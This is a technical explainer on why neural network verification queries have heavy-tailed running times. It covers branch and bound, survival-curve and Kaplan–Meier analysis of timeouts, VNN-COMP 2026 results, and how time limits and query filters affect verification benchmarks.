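# Heavy-tailed running times and timeouts in neural network verification benchmarks

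## What a verification query is and why some take far longer than others

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in some region, rather than on a sample. A program called a verifier takes a network and a property the network should have, and either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. Researchers have tried verifiers on networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft, predict power flows in a grid and recognise road signs. Since 2020, an annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared the leading verifiers on shared problems.

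A query, the unit of work in verification, consists of one network, one property and one time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call this an instance in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Because the time limit is part of the query, the same network and property with limits of 100 and 600 seconds are two different queries, and a verifier may answer only the one with the longer limit.

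Most research concerns a single property, local robustness. Take an image x that the network classifies correctly, with label y, and a small radius ε. The property is that every input x′ within ε of x keeps the label of x:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε: argmax_j f_j(x′) = y

Here f_j(x′) is the network's score for class j, and ‖·‖∞ measures the largest change to any single pixel, so the region is a box around x. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reduce the question to the sign of one number, the smallest margin by which the right class beats a rival anywhere in the box:

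m* = min over x′ in the box, and over j ≠ y, of f_y(x′) − f_j(x′)

The query is robust if m* is positive and violated if m* is negative, in which case some x′ in the box is a counterexample. Computing m* exactly is NP-hard, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. A run that ends without an answer, usually because of a timeout, leaves the query unsolved.

A verifier spends far more time on some queries than on others. In *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025) ran α,β-CROWN, which also won the 2026 competition, on 500 image queries with a limit of 600 seconds each. It answered 193. If the other 307 all ran to the limit, they used 51.2 of the total 51.7 GPU-hours.

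### From attack to branching

A modern verifier tries fast methods before slow ones and stops as soon as one of them resolves the query. It usually starts with an adversarial attack. The standard choice, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point in the box, repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the margin, and moves back to the box whenever a step leaves it. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. If the attack finds a point with a negative margin, the verifier stops and reports that the property is violated. If it finds none, the property may still be violated, because the attack checks only a few points.

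Next, the verifier tries to prove robustness with fast, approximate bounds. This is difficult because of the ReLU, the activation function in most of these networks, which turns its input z into max(0, z). *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2021) distinguishes three cases, based on the range l ≤ z ≤ u that z can take over the box. If l ≥ 0, the neuron outputs z unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, it outputs zero. In both cases the neuron is linear and therefore easy to bound. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning that the sign of z depends on the choice of x′.

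CROWN bounds the output of each unstable neuron between two straight lines. The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph over the neuron's input range, and the lower line passes through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers to get a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the input, and the minimum of this linear function over a box can be calculated directly. If that minimum is positive, the run ends with the result "robust", but a negative value may only mean that the lines were too loose. The computation takes polynomial time and runs well on a GPU. Wang and colleagues say it is up to a few orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program for the same purpose.

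If CROWN's bound is too loose to prove the property, α-CROWN adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after any adjustment. Each adjustment requires another round of bound computation.

Only queries still undecided after these steps reach branch and bound. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works in α,β-CROWN. The verifier keeps a pool of open subproblems. It takes one out, picks an unstable neuron and makes two new subproblems, one with z ≥ 0 and one with z < 0. The neuron is linear in both, so the bounds tighten. The verifier closes any new subproblem with a positive bound and puts the rest back into the pool. The run ends as robust if the pool is empty or as violated if the verifier finds a real counterexample,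 and otherwise continues until the time limit. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, the subproblem is a linear program that a solver can answer exactly, so the method is complete for ReLU networks, meaning that it always answers given unlimited time. This argument fails for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, because no single split makes a neuron linear.

### Three unstable neurons by hand

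A toy network shows how the tree grows. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1 (so x is the origin and ε is 1), and three neurons:

A = max(0, x₁)
B = max(0, 2A − 1 + 0.5x₂)
C = max(0, 2A − 1 − 0.5x₂)

The margin is 0.8 + 2A − B − C. The input to A ranges from −1 to 1 and the inputs to B and C from −1.5 to 1.5, so all three neurons are unstable. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses a cruder bound than CROWN's. It writes out the formula of every neuron whose input has a fixed sign, cancels terms where possible, and gives each remaining quantity its worst value separately. A neuron is "on" when its input is at least zero and "off" when its input is negative.

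| Signs fixed | Lower bound on the margin | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2.2 | split on A |
| A off | 0.8 | closed |
| A on | −2.2 | split on B |
| A on, B on | −0.2 | split on C |
| A on, B off | −0.7 | split on C |
| A on, B on, C on | 0.8 | closed |
| A on, B on, C off | 1.3 | closed |
| A on, B off, C on | 1.3 | closed |
| A on, B off, C off | 0.8 | closed |

The query is robust, and the proof took nine subproblems, five of them leaves. A full tree over three neurons has fifteen subproblems and eight leaves. The proof needed fewer because with A off (second row), the inputs to B and C cannot rise above −0.5, so both are also off and nothing is left to split.

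Splitting on B and then on C, and never on A, shrinks the tree further, to seven subproblems. With CROWN's straight lines, no splitting would have been necessary, because they give a lower bound of 0.3 on the original problem. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) treats earlier verifiers as special cases of one scheme that leaves these choices open: how to bound a subproblem, where to split it, and which one to take next.

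With k unstable neurons, the tree can have up to 2^k leaves. The running time also depends on how long each branch takes. In the 2021 experiments of Wang and colleagues on a small image classifier, a verifier that solved a linear program for every subproblem averaged 2.3 seconds per branch. With the same splitting rule, β-CROWN, which includes the split constraints in its fast bound computation, averaged about 0.4 milliseconds on a GPU. At the faster rate, 2^20 branches take about eight minutes and 2^30 take about five and a half days, so ten more levels of necessary splitting can take a query from finishing within a generous time limit to exceeding any practical one.

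The worst case doesn't reliably predict how long a particular query will take. The aircraft networks in the competition's ACAS Xu benchmark have 300 neurons each, which gives up to 2^300 combinations of neuron states, more than any computer could check. Yet three verifiers answered all 186 queries under a limit of about two minutes. Good bounds let a verifier settle most branches near the top of the search tree, and because these networks have only five inputs, it can also split the input box instead of the neurons.

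### Violated queries tend to end sooner

A verifier can stop on a violated query as soon as it finds one counterexample, but on a robust query it must close every branch. If we change the toy network's margin to 0.8 + A − B − C, the query becomes violated, because the margin is −0.2 at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0. An attack that lowers the margin in small steps reaches a counterexample from about 31% of random starting points. From the rest, it gets stuck in a flat region where the margin is 0.8. One successful start is enough to finish the query without building a tree.

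One entrant in the 2026 competition, SuperSimple, runs only the stages before branching (PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN), so its results show roughly how much those stages can do. Ladner and colleagues credit it with 1,007 violated and 544 robust queries in the main track, compared with 1,182 and 1,982 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. SuperSimple therefore found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs.

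Those percentages need some care because SuperSimple ran without a GPU, was counted on 17 benchmarks against 24 for the winner, α,β-CROWN, and gave 14 incorrect answers. They also depend on which queries the benchmarks include. The people who proposed the CIFAR-100 image benchmark had removed every query that plain CROWN could prove. On the remaining queries, SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN each found 33 counterexamples, but α,β-CROWN proved 127 queries robust and SuperSimple proved none. On cora_2024, another image benchmark, with no such filter in its description, SuperSimple answered 147 of 180 queries and α,β-CROWN answered 152.

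Violated queries are not always quick either. If the counterexamples occupy a tiny part of the box, the attack can miss them, and the verifier then has to search the tree. How long that takes depends on the order of the search. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. A verifier that takes subproblems in the order they were created bounds seven of them before it finds the counterexample, while one that expands the worse-looking half first needs five.

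On a robust query, the same reordering doesn't save time, because the verifier has to close every subproblem anyway. But choosing a different neuron to split changes the tree itself and can shorten a proof, as it did in the toy network. For the small image classifier of Wang and colleagues, a better splitting rule cut the average number of branches from about 510,000 to 208,000 with the same bounding method.

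### Two distributions of running time

"The distribution of running times" can mean two things. Running one verifier once on each of 500 queries gives a distribution across queries, which reflects differences in difficulty as well as chance in each run. Running a randomized verifier 500 times on one query, with a new random seed each time, gives a distribution across seeds, which reflects chance alone. Chance can enter through the starting points of the attack or through the search order. For example, one version of Zhang and colleagues' method chooses subproblems partly at random, so repeated runs explore the tree differently. A fully deterministic verifier has no spread across seeds, even if its times vary widely across queries.

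Confusing variation between problems with variation between runs on the same problem leads to wrong conclusions. *Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 2013) studies algorithms whose answers are always correct but whose running time is random, and argues for measuring the running-time distribution separately for each problem. It tests WSAT, a randomized solver for logical formulas, on 100 random formulas with 1,000 runs on each. On single formulas, the number of steps followed an exponential distribution fairly closely. The average over all 100 formulas did not, because it mixed easy formulas with some much harder ones. A long tail in pooled results may therefore come from differences in difficulty between problems rather than luck on any one problem, and restarting a run can change only the luck.

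Researchers usually describe either distribution by its survival function S(t), the probability that a run is still unfinished at time t. In practice, S(t) is the fraction of queries, or of repeated runs, still going after t seconds. In an exponential distribution, S(t) falls by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Repeated attacks on the violated toy network behave this way because each new start fails with probability 0.69. The chance of still having no counterexample after n starts is therefore 0.69^n, or about 2% after ten.

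A distribution of running times has a heavy tail if its survival function S(t), the fraction of runs still unfinished at time t, falls more slowly than any exponential, for instance as a power t^(−a). Suppose that 10% of runs are unfinished at a time limit of 100 seconds. If the distribution is exponential, doubling the limit leaves 1% unfinished, and practically none remain at 1,000 seconds. If S(t) falls as 1/t, doubling the limit leaves 5%, and 1% remain at 1,000 seconds. Branch and bound could plausibly produce long tails across queries, because a modest increase in the depth of the tree multiplies the work, but measurements are needed to tell whether those tails are heavy in the strict sense.

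Time limits make that measurement harder. When a run hits a limit of 100 seconds, its running time is censored, meaning we know only that it is longer than 100 seconds. Recording it as 100 makes the verifier look faster than it is, and dropping it makes the verifier look faster still. The competition's limits also differ between benchmarks, with 20 seconds for a set of text-classification queries, 116 for ACAS Xu and 100 for CIFAR-100, so pooled results contain times censored at different points. Unsolved queries that are not timeouts need separate treatment. SuperSimple stops without an answer once its last bound fails, perhaps after a few seconds, and a longer limit would not change that result.

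## Measuring how long queries take

A pilot run on about a hundred queries, picked at random from the planned benchmark, gives a first estimate of how long a verifier takes. If a fifth of them stay unsolved, the standard error on that share is four percentage points, which is precise enough for planning. The pilot needs a longer time limit than the benchmark will have, because the number of queries solved within 100 seconds can be worked out from 600-second runs, but not the other way round. However, a verifier may adjust its search to the time limit. In VNN-COMP, for example, each verifier receives the limit along with the network and the property. Repeating a few pilot queries at the shorter limit shows whether the times change.

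### What to log

For each run, the log should record the verdict, the time, the last stage the verifier reached, the reason it stopped, the random seed, the hardware, the settings and the start-up time. The per-query table of VNN-COMP 2026 has only verdicts and times, with a dash wherever a verifier gave no answer.

A dash can stand for very different kinds of failure. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers, which check C code for errors, on neural networks written in C. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 queries, and each run was limited to 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory. One verifier, ESBMC, timed out on 539 queries and ran out of memory on another 211. Another, 2LS, timed out on only four but gave up on 894 with the result "unknown". A longer time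 limit might let ESBMC solve some of the queries it timed out on, but it would make almost no difference for 2LS.

The verifier's own label isn't always reliable either. CBMC has 340 recorded errors and no timeouts because it returns an error code where other programs report a timeout. Across the eight verifiers, 43% of the runs without an answer are labeled "timeout", but more than half of all runs without an answer stopped close to the 900-second limit. Recording both the exit message and the elapsed time makes it possible to identify such cases.

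The stage a verifier had reached when it timed out is harder to reconstruct afterwards. On one group of networks, ESBMC's memory use rose with network size, then dropped to almost nothing for networks with more than about 6,000 parameters. Manino and colleagues think ESBMC ran out of time on these larger networks before it reached its solver, which uses a lot of memory, but they had to infer this from the memory curve.

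Measurements should also specify whether "time" means processor time or wall-clock time. NeuroCodeBench limits processor time to 900 seconds and allows four cores, so a program that keeps all four busy reaches the limit after 225 seconds of wall-clock time. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, point out that a CPU verifier can work on one query per core, while a GPU verifier uses the whole card for a single query. The log should therefore include how many queries ran at once. It should also include the verifier's settings, because competition entrants tune their verifiers to the benchmarks in advance and most users use the default settings.

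Start-up time matters mainly for short runs. To measure it, Ladner and colleagues ran each verifier on trivial networks and took its shortest running time. For a randomized verifier, it is also worth running ten of the pilot queries ten times each with different seeds, to see how much of the spread in running times is due to chance.

### Plotting the times without losing the unfinished runs

Solver competitions usually present running times in a cactus plot, which sorts the times of the answered queries from shortest to longest and plots the k-th time against k. The curve shows how many queries the verifier answers within any given time, and a steep rise at the right-hand end means that each further answer takes a lot more time. The curve leaves out unsolved queries and stops early, so the plot needs a mark at the total number of queries.

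A survival plot, which shows S(t) against t, contains the same information and includes the unsolved queries. With logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law t^(−a) is a straight line with slope −a, while an exponential curve bends down more and more steeply. The difference is hard to see on linear axes because the last few percent of runs are squeezed against the bottom of the plot.

If every run has the same time limit, S(t) is a simple fraction. With mixed limits, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard tool of medical statistics, makes use of each run for as long as it lasted. Let t₁ < t₂ < … be the times at which at least one run finished with an answer, d_i the number that finished at t_i, and n_i the number still going just before. Then

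S(t) = product over all t_i ≤ t of (1 − d_i / n_i)

A run that reaches its time limit counts in n_i up to that moment and then drops out. For example, ten queries might come from two sets with time limits of 20 and 100 seconds. Their times in seconds are 1, 1, 3, 8, 20+, 20+, 35, 60, 100+ and 100+, where the plus sign marks a timeout.

| Time (s) | Still running, n_i | Finished, d_i | 1 − d_i/n_i | S(t) |
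|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 35 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.30 |

By this estimate, 30% of such queries take longer than 100 seconds. Leaving out the two runs that stopped at 20 seconds would give 25%, and assuming that both would have lasted past 100 seconds would give 40%. The estimate is imprecise because it uses only ten queries. Its standard error is 0.17 by the usual formula, S(t) times the square root of the sum of d_i / (n_i(n_i − d_i)).

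The method assumes that a query's time limit is independent of how long the query would take. That is doubtful for pooled competition results. Whoever proposes a VNN-COMP benchmark sets its time limits, and the rules cap their sum at six hours per benchmark, so a benchmark with a thousand queries gets short limits however hard the queries are. It is safer to estimate S(t) separately for each benchmark.

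A run that crashes or gives up will not produce an answer later, so it should be counted as unfinished right up to the time limit. Treating it as censored at the moment it stopped assumes that it would have gone on to finish like the others. For example, 2LS solved 14 of 912 queries and returned "unknown" on 894. If all the "unknown" results came before its first answer, censoring them would leave only 18 runs, 14 of them answered, and 2LS would appear to solve nearly four in five queries.

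### α,β-CROWN on the CIFAR-100 queries

α,β-CROWN answered 160 of the 200 CIFAR-100 queries in VNN-COMP 2026 within the 100-second limit. The table below sorts 99 of those 160 times, covering all 33 violated queries and 66 of the 127 proofs.

| Time (s) | Violated | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.3 | 33 | 0 |
| 2.4–4.4 | 0 | 14 |
| 4.5–17.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 17.6–21 | 0 | 34 |
| 23–26 | 0 | 15 |
| 26–34 | 0 | 3 |

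The 61 proofs outside the table could change the size of the bands, and some may have taken much longer. Two of them are for queries that vibecheck, the competition's runner-up, failed to answer. So the table shows where the answers bunch together but not how many arrived in the last minute.

Among queries 0 to 99, 31 of the 36 proofs in the table took between 18.0 and 19.6 seconds. Among queries 100 to 199, the main group took about 24 or 25 seconds. The benchmark has 100 queries on each of two networks, so the second hundred are probably on the larger one.

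Many of α,β-CROWN's proofs take about 19 seconds, most likely because it does a fixed block of work lasting about 15 seconds and the proofs succeed soon afterwards. The similar times are unlikely to be a coincidence, because the queries vary in difficulty. α,β-CROWN needed 19.0 seconds for query 45 and 18.8 for query 48, whereas PyRAT, which came third, proved query 45 in 4.6 seconds and never answered query 48.

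Only the first cluster has a fairly clear link to a stage. The violated queries at about one second are almost certainly successes of the adversarial attack, since SuperSimple found just as many with its attack alone. The proofs near 2.5 seconds could come from α-CROWN's bounds or from the first few rounds of branching. SuperSimple proved nothing here, which suggests branching, though its hardware and settings were different. The 15-second gap could come from the search for cutting planes, extra constraints that α,β-CROWN uses to tighten its bounds. This is a guess, because Ladner and colleagues give no stage timings, but adding a column for them to the log would settle it.

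NeuralSAT shows the same kind of floor on ACAS Xu, the aircraft benchmark. Its proofs for queries 138 to 179 all took between 11.3 and 11.8 seconds. Another verifier, nnenum, proved the same queries in 0.04 to 0.36 seconds, a ninefold range that NeuralSAT's times do not reflect. When times bunch like this, a smooth curve fitted to them reflects the program's schedule as much as the difficulty of the queries.

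The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out the easiest proofs, so a smaller share of its queries also finish quickly than would on a random set of images.

### A benchmark with a different shape

Manino and colleagues plotted the running times of all eight verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0 together and found correct verdicts spread fairly evenly over the 900-second time limit. Incorrect verdicts, about 3% of all runs, came almost entirely in the first few seconds. Almost a third of the runs without a verdict also ended that early, mostly because the verifier rejected the program.

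Part of the evenness may come from pooling the results. If each of the eight verifiers had running times clustered in a different place, the combined plot would still look smooth. The queries also range from a single activation function to networks with 170,000 parameters, and the benchmark's designers wanted difficulty to rise gradually. Separate plots for each verifier and each category would show whether any one distribution is smooth.

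The two shapes suggest different gains from a longer limit. If correct answers are still arriving steadily at 900 seconds, another 300 seconds should bring more. On CIFAR-100, new answers drop off sharply over time. On queries 100 to 199, vibecheck found all 18 counterexamples within four seconds. It proved nine queries in 11 to 17 seconds and another 49 in 22 to 36 seconds. After that it answered only three more, at 43, 44 and 68 seconds, and 21 queries were still open at the limit.

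### Is the tail heavy?

A curve that flattens out with 21% of queries unsolved suggests a heavy tail, but confirming one depends on the curve's shape after 100 seconds, where several families of curves are possible.

In a power law, S(t) = (t/t₀)^(−a) for t ≥ t₀, so doubling the time always cuts the unfinished share by the same factor, 2^a. If a is 1 or less, the mean running time is infinite, and in practice the average keeps growing as the limit goes up. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the running time follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

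S(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. On a log-log plot this curve bends gently downwards, and its mean is always finite. In a Weibull distribution, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k). With k = 1 it is the exponential, and with k below 1 it falls more slowly than any exponential. All three can therefore be heavy in the strict sense, but they make different predictions about the slowest queries. The next table shows what happens if 40% of queries are unfinished at 10 seconds and 20% at 100 seconds.

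| Curve | Unfinished at 1,000 s | Unfinished at 10,000 s |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 10% | 5% |
| Log-normal | 7.6% | 2.2% |
| Weibull | 5.9% | 0.7% |
| Exponential from 10 s onwards | 0.02% | practically none |

Even a tenfold increase in the time limit would barely distinguish the first three. On a benchmark of 200 queries, they predict that 20, 15 and 12 will be unfinished after 1,000 seconds, and such counts vary by three or four by chance alone.

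The vibecheck times given above for 100 queries don't even rule out an exponential tail. At 36 seconds, 24 queries were unfinished. We can fit a curve to the times beyond that point by maximum likelihood, where each answer contributes the probability density at its time and each run that hit the limit contributes the probability S(100). The best exponential has a mean of 464 seconds beyond 36 seconds, and the best power law has an exponent a of 0.13. Both correctly predict 21 unfinished queries at 100 seconds. The power law makes the data about 1.8 times as likely as the exponential does, which is far too little to choose between them. But the exponential predicts 3 unfinished queries at 1,000 seconds and 0 after an hour, while the power law predicts 15 and 13. Running the 21 open queries for an hour each would take at most 21 hours on one machine and would easily distinguish these two curves.

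Queries that differ in difficulty can produce a nearly straight line on a log-log plot even if no single query has a heavy-tailed running time. Suppose that each query has an exponential running time, with a mean of 1 second for 70% of queries, 10 seconds for 21%, 100 seconds for 7% and 1,000 seconds for 2%. Out of 1,000 queries, about 537 are unfinished after 1 second, 160 after 10 and 44 after 100. Each tenfold increase in time divides the count by roughly 3.5, much as it would under a power law. The count then falls faster, to about 7 at 1,000 seconds and none at 10,000, but measurements that stop at 100 seconds would miss this.

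A complete verifier eventually finishes every query on a ReLU network, so S(t) cannot follow a power law indefinitely on a fixed benchmark. It is more useful to test whether S(t) follows one over the range of running times that someone might allow in practice.

### Published fits and how to test one

A search found no published fit of any of these curves to the running times of a neural network verifier. Log-normal curves have been reported for critical radii, the sizes of the smallest changes to an input that alter a network's answer, but these are distances rather than running times.

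*Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (Lorenz and Wörz, 2022) reviews the many distributions fitted to the running times of solvers for logical formulas and related puzzles, and these fits disagree. For backtracking programs on random constraint problems, one early study found a Weibull distribution when the problem had a solution and a log-normal distribution when it had none, which is a good reason to fit violated and robust queries separately. Other researchers found power-law tails in backtracking search. For modern solvers that learn new constraints as they go, running times with several separate peaks required mixtures of Weibull distributions. This case looks most like α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100, where a single smooth curve would miss the gaps between running times.

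Many of these fits describe repeated runs on one problem, and they don't apply to a whole benchmark. *Neural Networks for Predicting Algorithm Runtime Distributions* (2017) compares four distribution families on single problems. The log-normal fit best for most combinations of solver and problem set, and the normal and exponential generally fit worse.

The choice of test also affects whether a poor fit in the tails is detected. Many studies use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest vertical gap between the observed and fitted distributions. Lorenz and Wörz call it nearly useless in the tails, where a fit can have a large relative error but only a tiny absolute gap. With 200 queries, the test rejects a curve at the usual 5% level only when the gap reaches almost 10 percentage points. A curve that predicts 1% of queries are unfinished when the true figure is 5% would therefore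 pass. Lorenz and Wörz instead use a chi-squared test, which compares observed and expected counts in bins across the whole range.

Plots on logarithmic axes are a useful check on any such test. On ordinary axes, a log-normal curve fitted to a solver's results in *Evidence for Long-Tails in SLS Algorithms* (2021) looked the same as the data. The study therefore also plots both tails on logarithmic axes, where small probabilities take up as much room as large ones, and these plots showed slight differences in a few cases. For a verifier with a fifth of its queries unsolved, the same plot would end at the time limit, before the part of the tail in dispute.

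## Choosing the queries and the time limit

A fixed amount of computing time allows many queries with short time limits or a few with long ones. In VNN-COMP, the time limits of all the queries in a benchmark may total at most six hours. Ladner and colleagues give the examples of six queries of an hour each and 100 queries of 3.6 minutes each. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) describes the same rule for the competition two years earlier.

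The table shows how precisely each split would measure the share of unsolved queries if the true share were 20%.

| Queries | Time limit each | Where it occurs | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 hour | example in the rules | 16 |
| 45 | 480 s | traffic signs | 6 |
| 100 | 216 s | example in the rules | 4 |
| 186 | 116 s | ACAS Xu | 3 |
| 1,080 | 20 s | safeNLP (text classification) | 1 |

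These figures assume that the queries are independent random samples, which they often aren't. The traffic-sign benchmark has three networks, three images for each network and five radii for each image. Its 45 queries come from only nine images, so the real uncertainty is larger than six points.

In the TLL benchmark, the time limit determines which queries are included. Its author generated 240 networks in eight sizes, and a script includes as many as fit into six hours. The 2026 edition had 32. Results under different time limits would come from different sets of networks, so they would not be directly comparable.

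Start-up time also matters more when limits are short. In 2026, nnenum took 0.9 seconds to start, α,β-CROWN took 5.6 and ACT, another entrant, took 10.9. Without a correction, ACT would lose more than half of a 20-second limit to start-up, but only about 2% of a 480-second one. The organizers therefore adjust each verifier's time limit for its start-up time. Anyone running a private benchmark with limits below about a minute should do the same.

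### What a longer limit would buy

The survival curve from the pilot run gives both the number of answers and the cost. With N queries and a time limit L,

answers = N × (1 − S(L))

running time = N × (area under S(t) from 0 to L)

The second formula holds because a fraction S(t) of the runs is still using the machine at time t. Raising the limit from L to 10L gives N × (S(L) − S(10L)) more answers. Only the runs unsolved at L continue, each for at most another 9L, so the extra machine time is at most 9L × N × S(L).

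Vibecheck left 21 of the second hundred CIFAR-100 queries unsolved at 100 seconds. The 79 solved queries took about 28 minutes altogether, and the 21 timeouts took 35. Raising the limit to 1,000 seconds would add at most 5.25 hours. The time it would probably add and the number of extra queries it would solve depend on the shape of the tail, and either of the curves fitted to these times in the previous section could still be right.

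| | Exponential tail | Power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| Further answers by 1,000 s | 18 | 6 |
| Extra running time | 2.3 hours | 4.3 hours |
| Time per further answer | 8 minutes | about 45 minutes |

If the power law is right, the same 4.3 hours would be enough to run about 400 new queries at the old limit, and vibecheck would solve about 320 of them. The new queries would cut the standard error on the unsolved share from four percentage points to under two, but they would not show what happens after 100 seconds. Running a few randomly chosen timeouts for much longer would show that in less computing time.

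The VNN-COMP cap adds to the disadvantage of long time limits because it applies to the total time allowed, not the time used. A six-hour cap allows 216 queries at 100 seconds each, of which vibecheck would solve about 171, or 21 queries at 1,000 seconds each, of which it would solve between 18 and 20.

The purpose of a benchmark sometimes sets a minimum time limit. Comparing rules for choosing which neuron to split requires giving each verifier enough time to make many splits. Bunel and colleagues tested such rules on a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a limit of one hour. Each linear program took more than two seconds, so a run could solve at most about 1,800 of them. They therefore trained a smaller version of the network, on which a linear program took 0.17 seconds and a run could solve about 21,000 in an hour.

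The extra splits changed which verifier did better. BaBSR is a branch-and-bound verifier that scores the unstable neurons and splits the one with the highest score, while MIPplanet solves the query with the commercial optimizer Gurobi. BaBSR clearly beat MIPplanet on the larger network, but MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the hardest queries of the smaller one. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's scores become less reliable after many splits, which a shorter time limit would have hidden.

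### ACAS Xu, from days to seconds

A heavy tail of running times can disappear quickly, as it did for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks. When researchers first tried to verify queries on these networks, in 2017, the running times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

Three years later, Bunel and colleagues ran a nearly identical set of 188 queries on a single processor core. Reluplex, the verifier introduced with these queries, answered 79.26% within two hours each, leaving 39 unsolved. BaBSB, which splits the input box instead of the neurons, answered 98.40% within one hour each, leaving three unsolved. BaBSB reached Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time, although some of that advantage may come from its linear-program solver, Gurobi, because Reluplex used a different and possibly slower one.

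In 2026, α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and PyRAT each answered all 186 queries under a limit of 116 seconds. PyRAT took 25.4 seconds on query 73 and vibecheck took 18.1 seconds on query 65, but they finished almost all the others in under ten seconds. Better methods explain only part of this change. All three verifiers also ran on machines with a GPU and 32 virtual processor cores, and the queries had been public since 2017, so developers could tune their verifiers to them.

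Verifiers from the same year can differ just as much. n2v, another 2026 entrant, answered only 63% of the ACAS Xu queries. In their digit experiments, Bunel and colleagues called a query "simple" if MIPplanet solved it within 100 seconds. Reluplex and three other verifiers timed out on all of these queries at the same limit. BaBSB, which did best on ACAS Xu, solved only some of them, because a digit image has 784 inputs to split, compared with five for an ACAS Xu network.

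Some queries seem hard for every verifier. Bunel and colleagues also varied the size and the margin of 27 small networks, and the running times of almost all methods rose and fell together. Queries with a margin close to zero were slow whether they were robust or violated. In ACAS Xu, query 65 took α,β-CROWN, vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT roughly four to ten times as long as a typical proof. So the order of difficulty partly carries over from one verifier to another, even though the running times do not.

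A published timeout rate should include the verifier's version and settings, the machine and the date. ACAS Xu can still expose a weak or faulty verifier, but it no longer distinguishes between the best three.

### Filters that remove the quick answers

Leaving out easy queries is one way to keep a benchmark difficult. The CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes queries that plain CROWN can prove, and TinyImageNet, another image benchmark, uses a similar filter.

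Suppose that the filter removes a share q of randomly chosen queries, all of which the verifier under test would have answered quickly. The verifier's survival curve then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − q) beyond those short running times. If CROWN can prove half of the random queries, a verifier that leaves 20% of the filtered benchmark unsolved would leave 10% of the random queries unsolved. On a log-log plot, the tail moves up but keeps its slope, so the filter does not create or hide a power law. Readers need q to convert between the two unsolved rates, so whoever builds the benchmark should publish it.

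The filter disadvantages verifiers that rely on fast bounds the most. SuperSimple proved nothing on TinyImageNet or CIFAR-100. A verifier with weaker bounds than CROWN benefits by comparison, because it might have failed on some of the queries that the filter removed. Because the filter removed these queries, the 20% that α,β-CROWN left unsolved on CIFAR-100 doesn't estimate how often it fails on an ordinary image.

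ViT, a benchmark on two small vision transformers, also excludes every query for which PGD found a counterexample using 1,000 random starts of 100 steps each. This takes away the advantage of verifiers with a good attack, and no entrant found a counterexample in 2026. α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 queries unsolved. Because the two filters remove both kinds of quick answer, that rate is an even weaker guide to ordinary images than the one for CIFAR-100.

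Another drawback of removing the violated queries, which the designers acknowledge, is that the benchmark may fail to expose verifiers that claim false proofs. ACT reported all 200 ViT queries as robust, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The higher count may reflect a real advance, but ACT also gave ten incorrect answers on two other benchmarks, and there is little chance of catching such errors on ViT.

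Adding a few queries with hidden counterexamples to a filtered benchmark would make false proofs easier to detect, as long as the results for these queries stay separate from the timeout rate. SoundnessBench contains such queries, designed so that standard attacks would miss the counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 of the counterexamples, SuperSimple found none, and NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers.

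### When one solver defines "hard"

In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) trained a graph neural network to choose which neuron to split. To test it, they needed queries of varying difficulty on CIFAR-10 images. A very small radius leaves most neurons stable, which makes the proof easy, and a large radius often makes a counterexample easy to find. For each image, they therefore ran a binary search with BaBSR, under a one-hour limit, to find a challenging radius in between. They kept only queries that BaBSR proved robust or failed to finish.

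Each query's label then depended on BaBSR's running time. Queries that took less than 800 seconds were "easy", those that took between 800 and 2,400 seconds were "medium", and the rest were "hard". The table gives the share of timeouts.

| Verifier | Easy (467 queries) | Medium (773) | Hard (426) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 0% | 0% | 41.3% |
| MIPplanet | 16.5% | 43.0% | 46.2% |
| BaBSR with the learned splitting rule | 0.2% | 0.4% | 21.6% |

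BaBSR's two zeros follow from the definitions of easy and medium queries, which exclude any query on which it times out. Lu and Kumar warn against comparing these zeros with the other figures.

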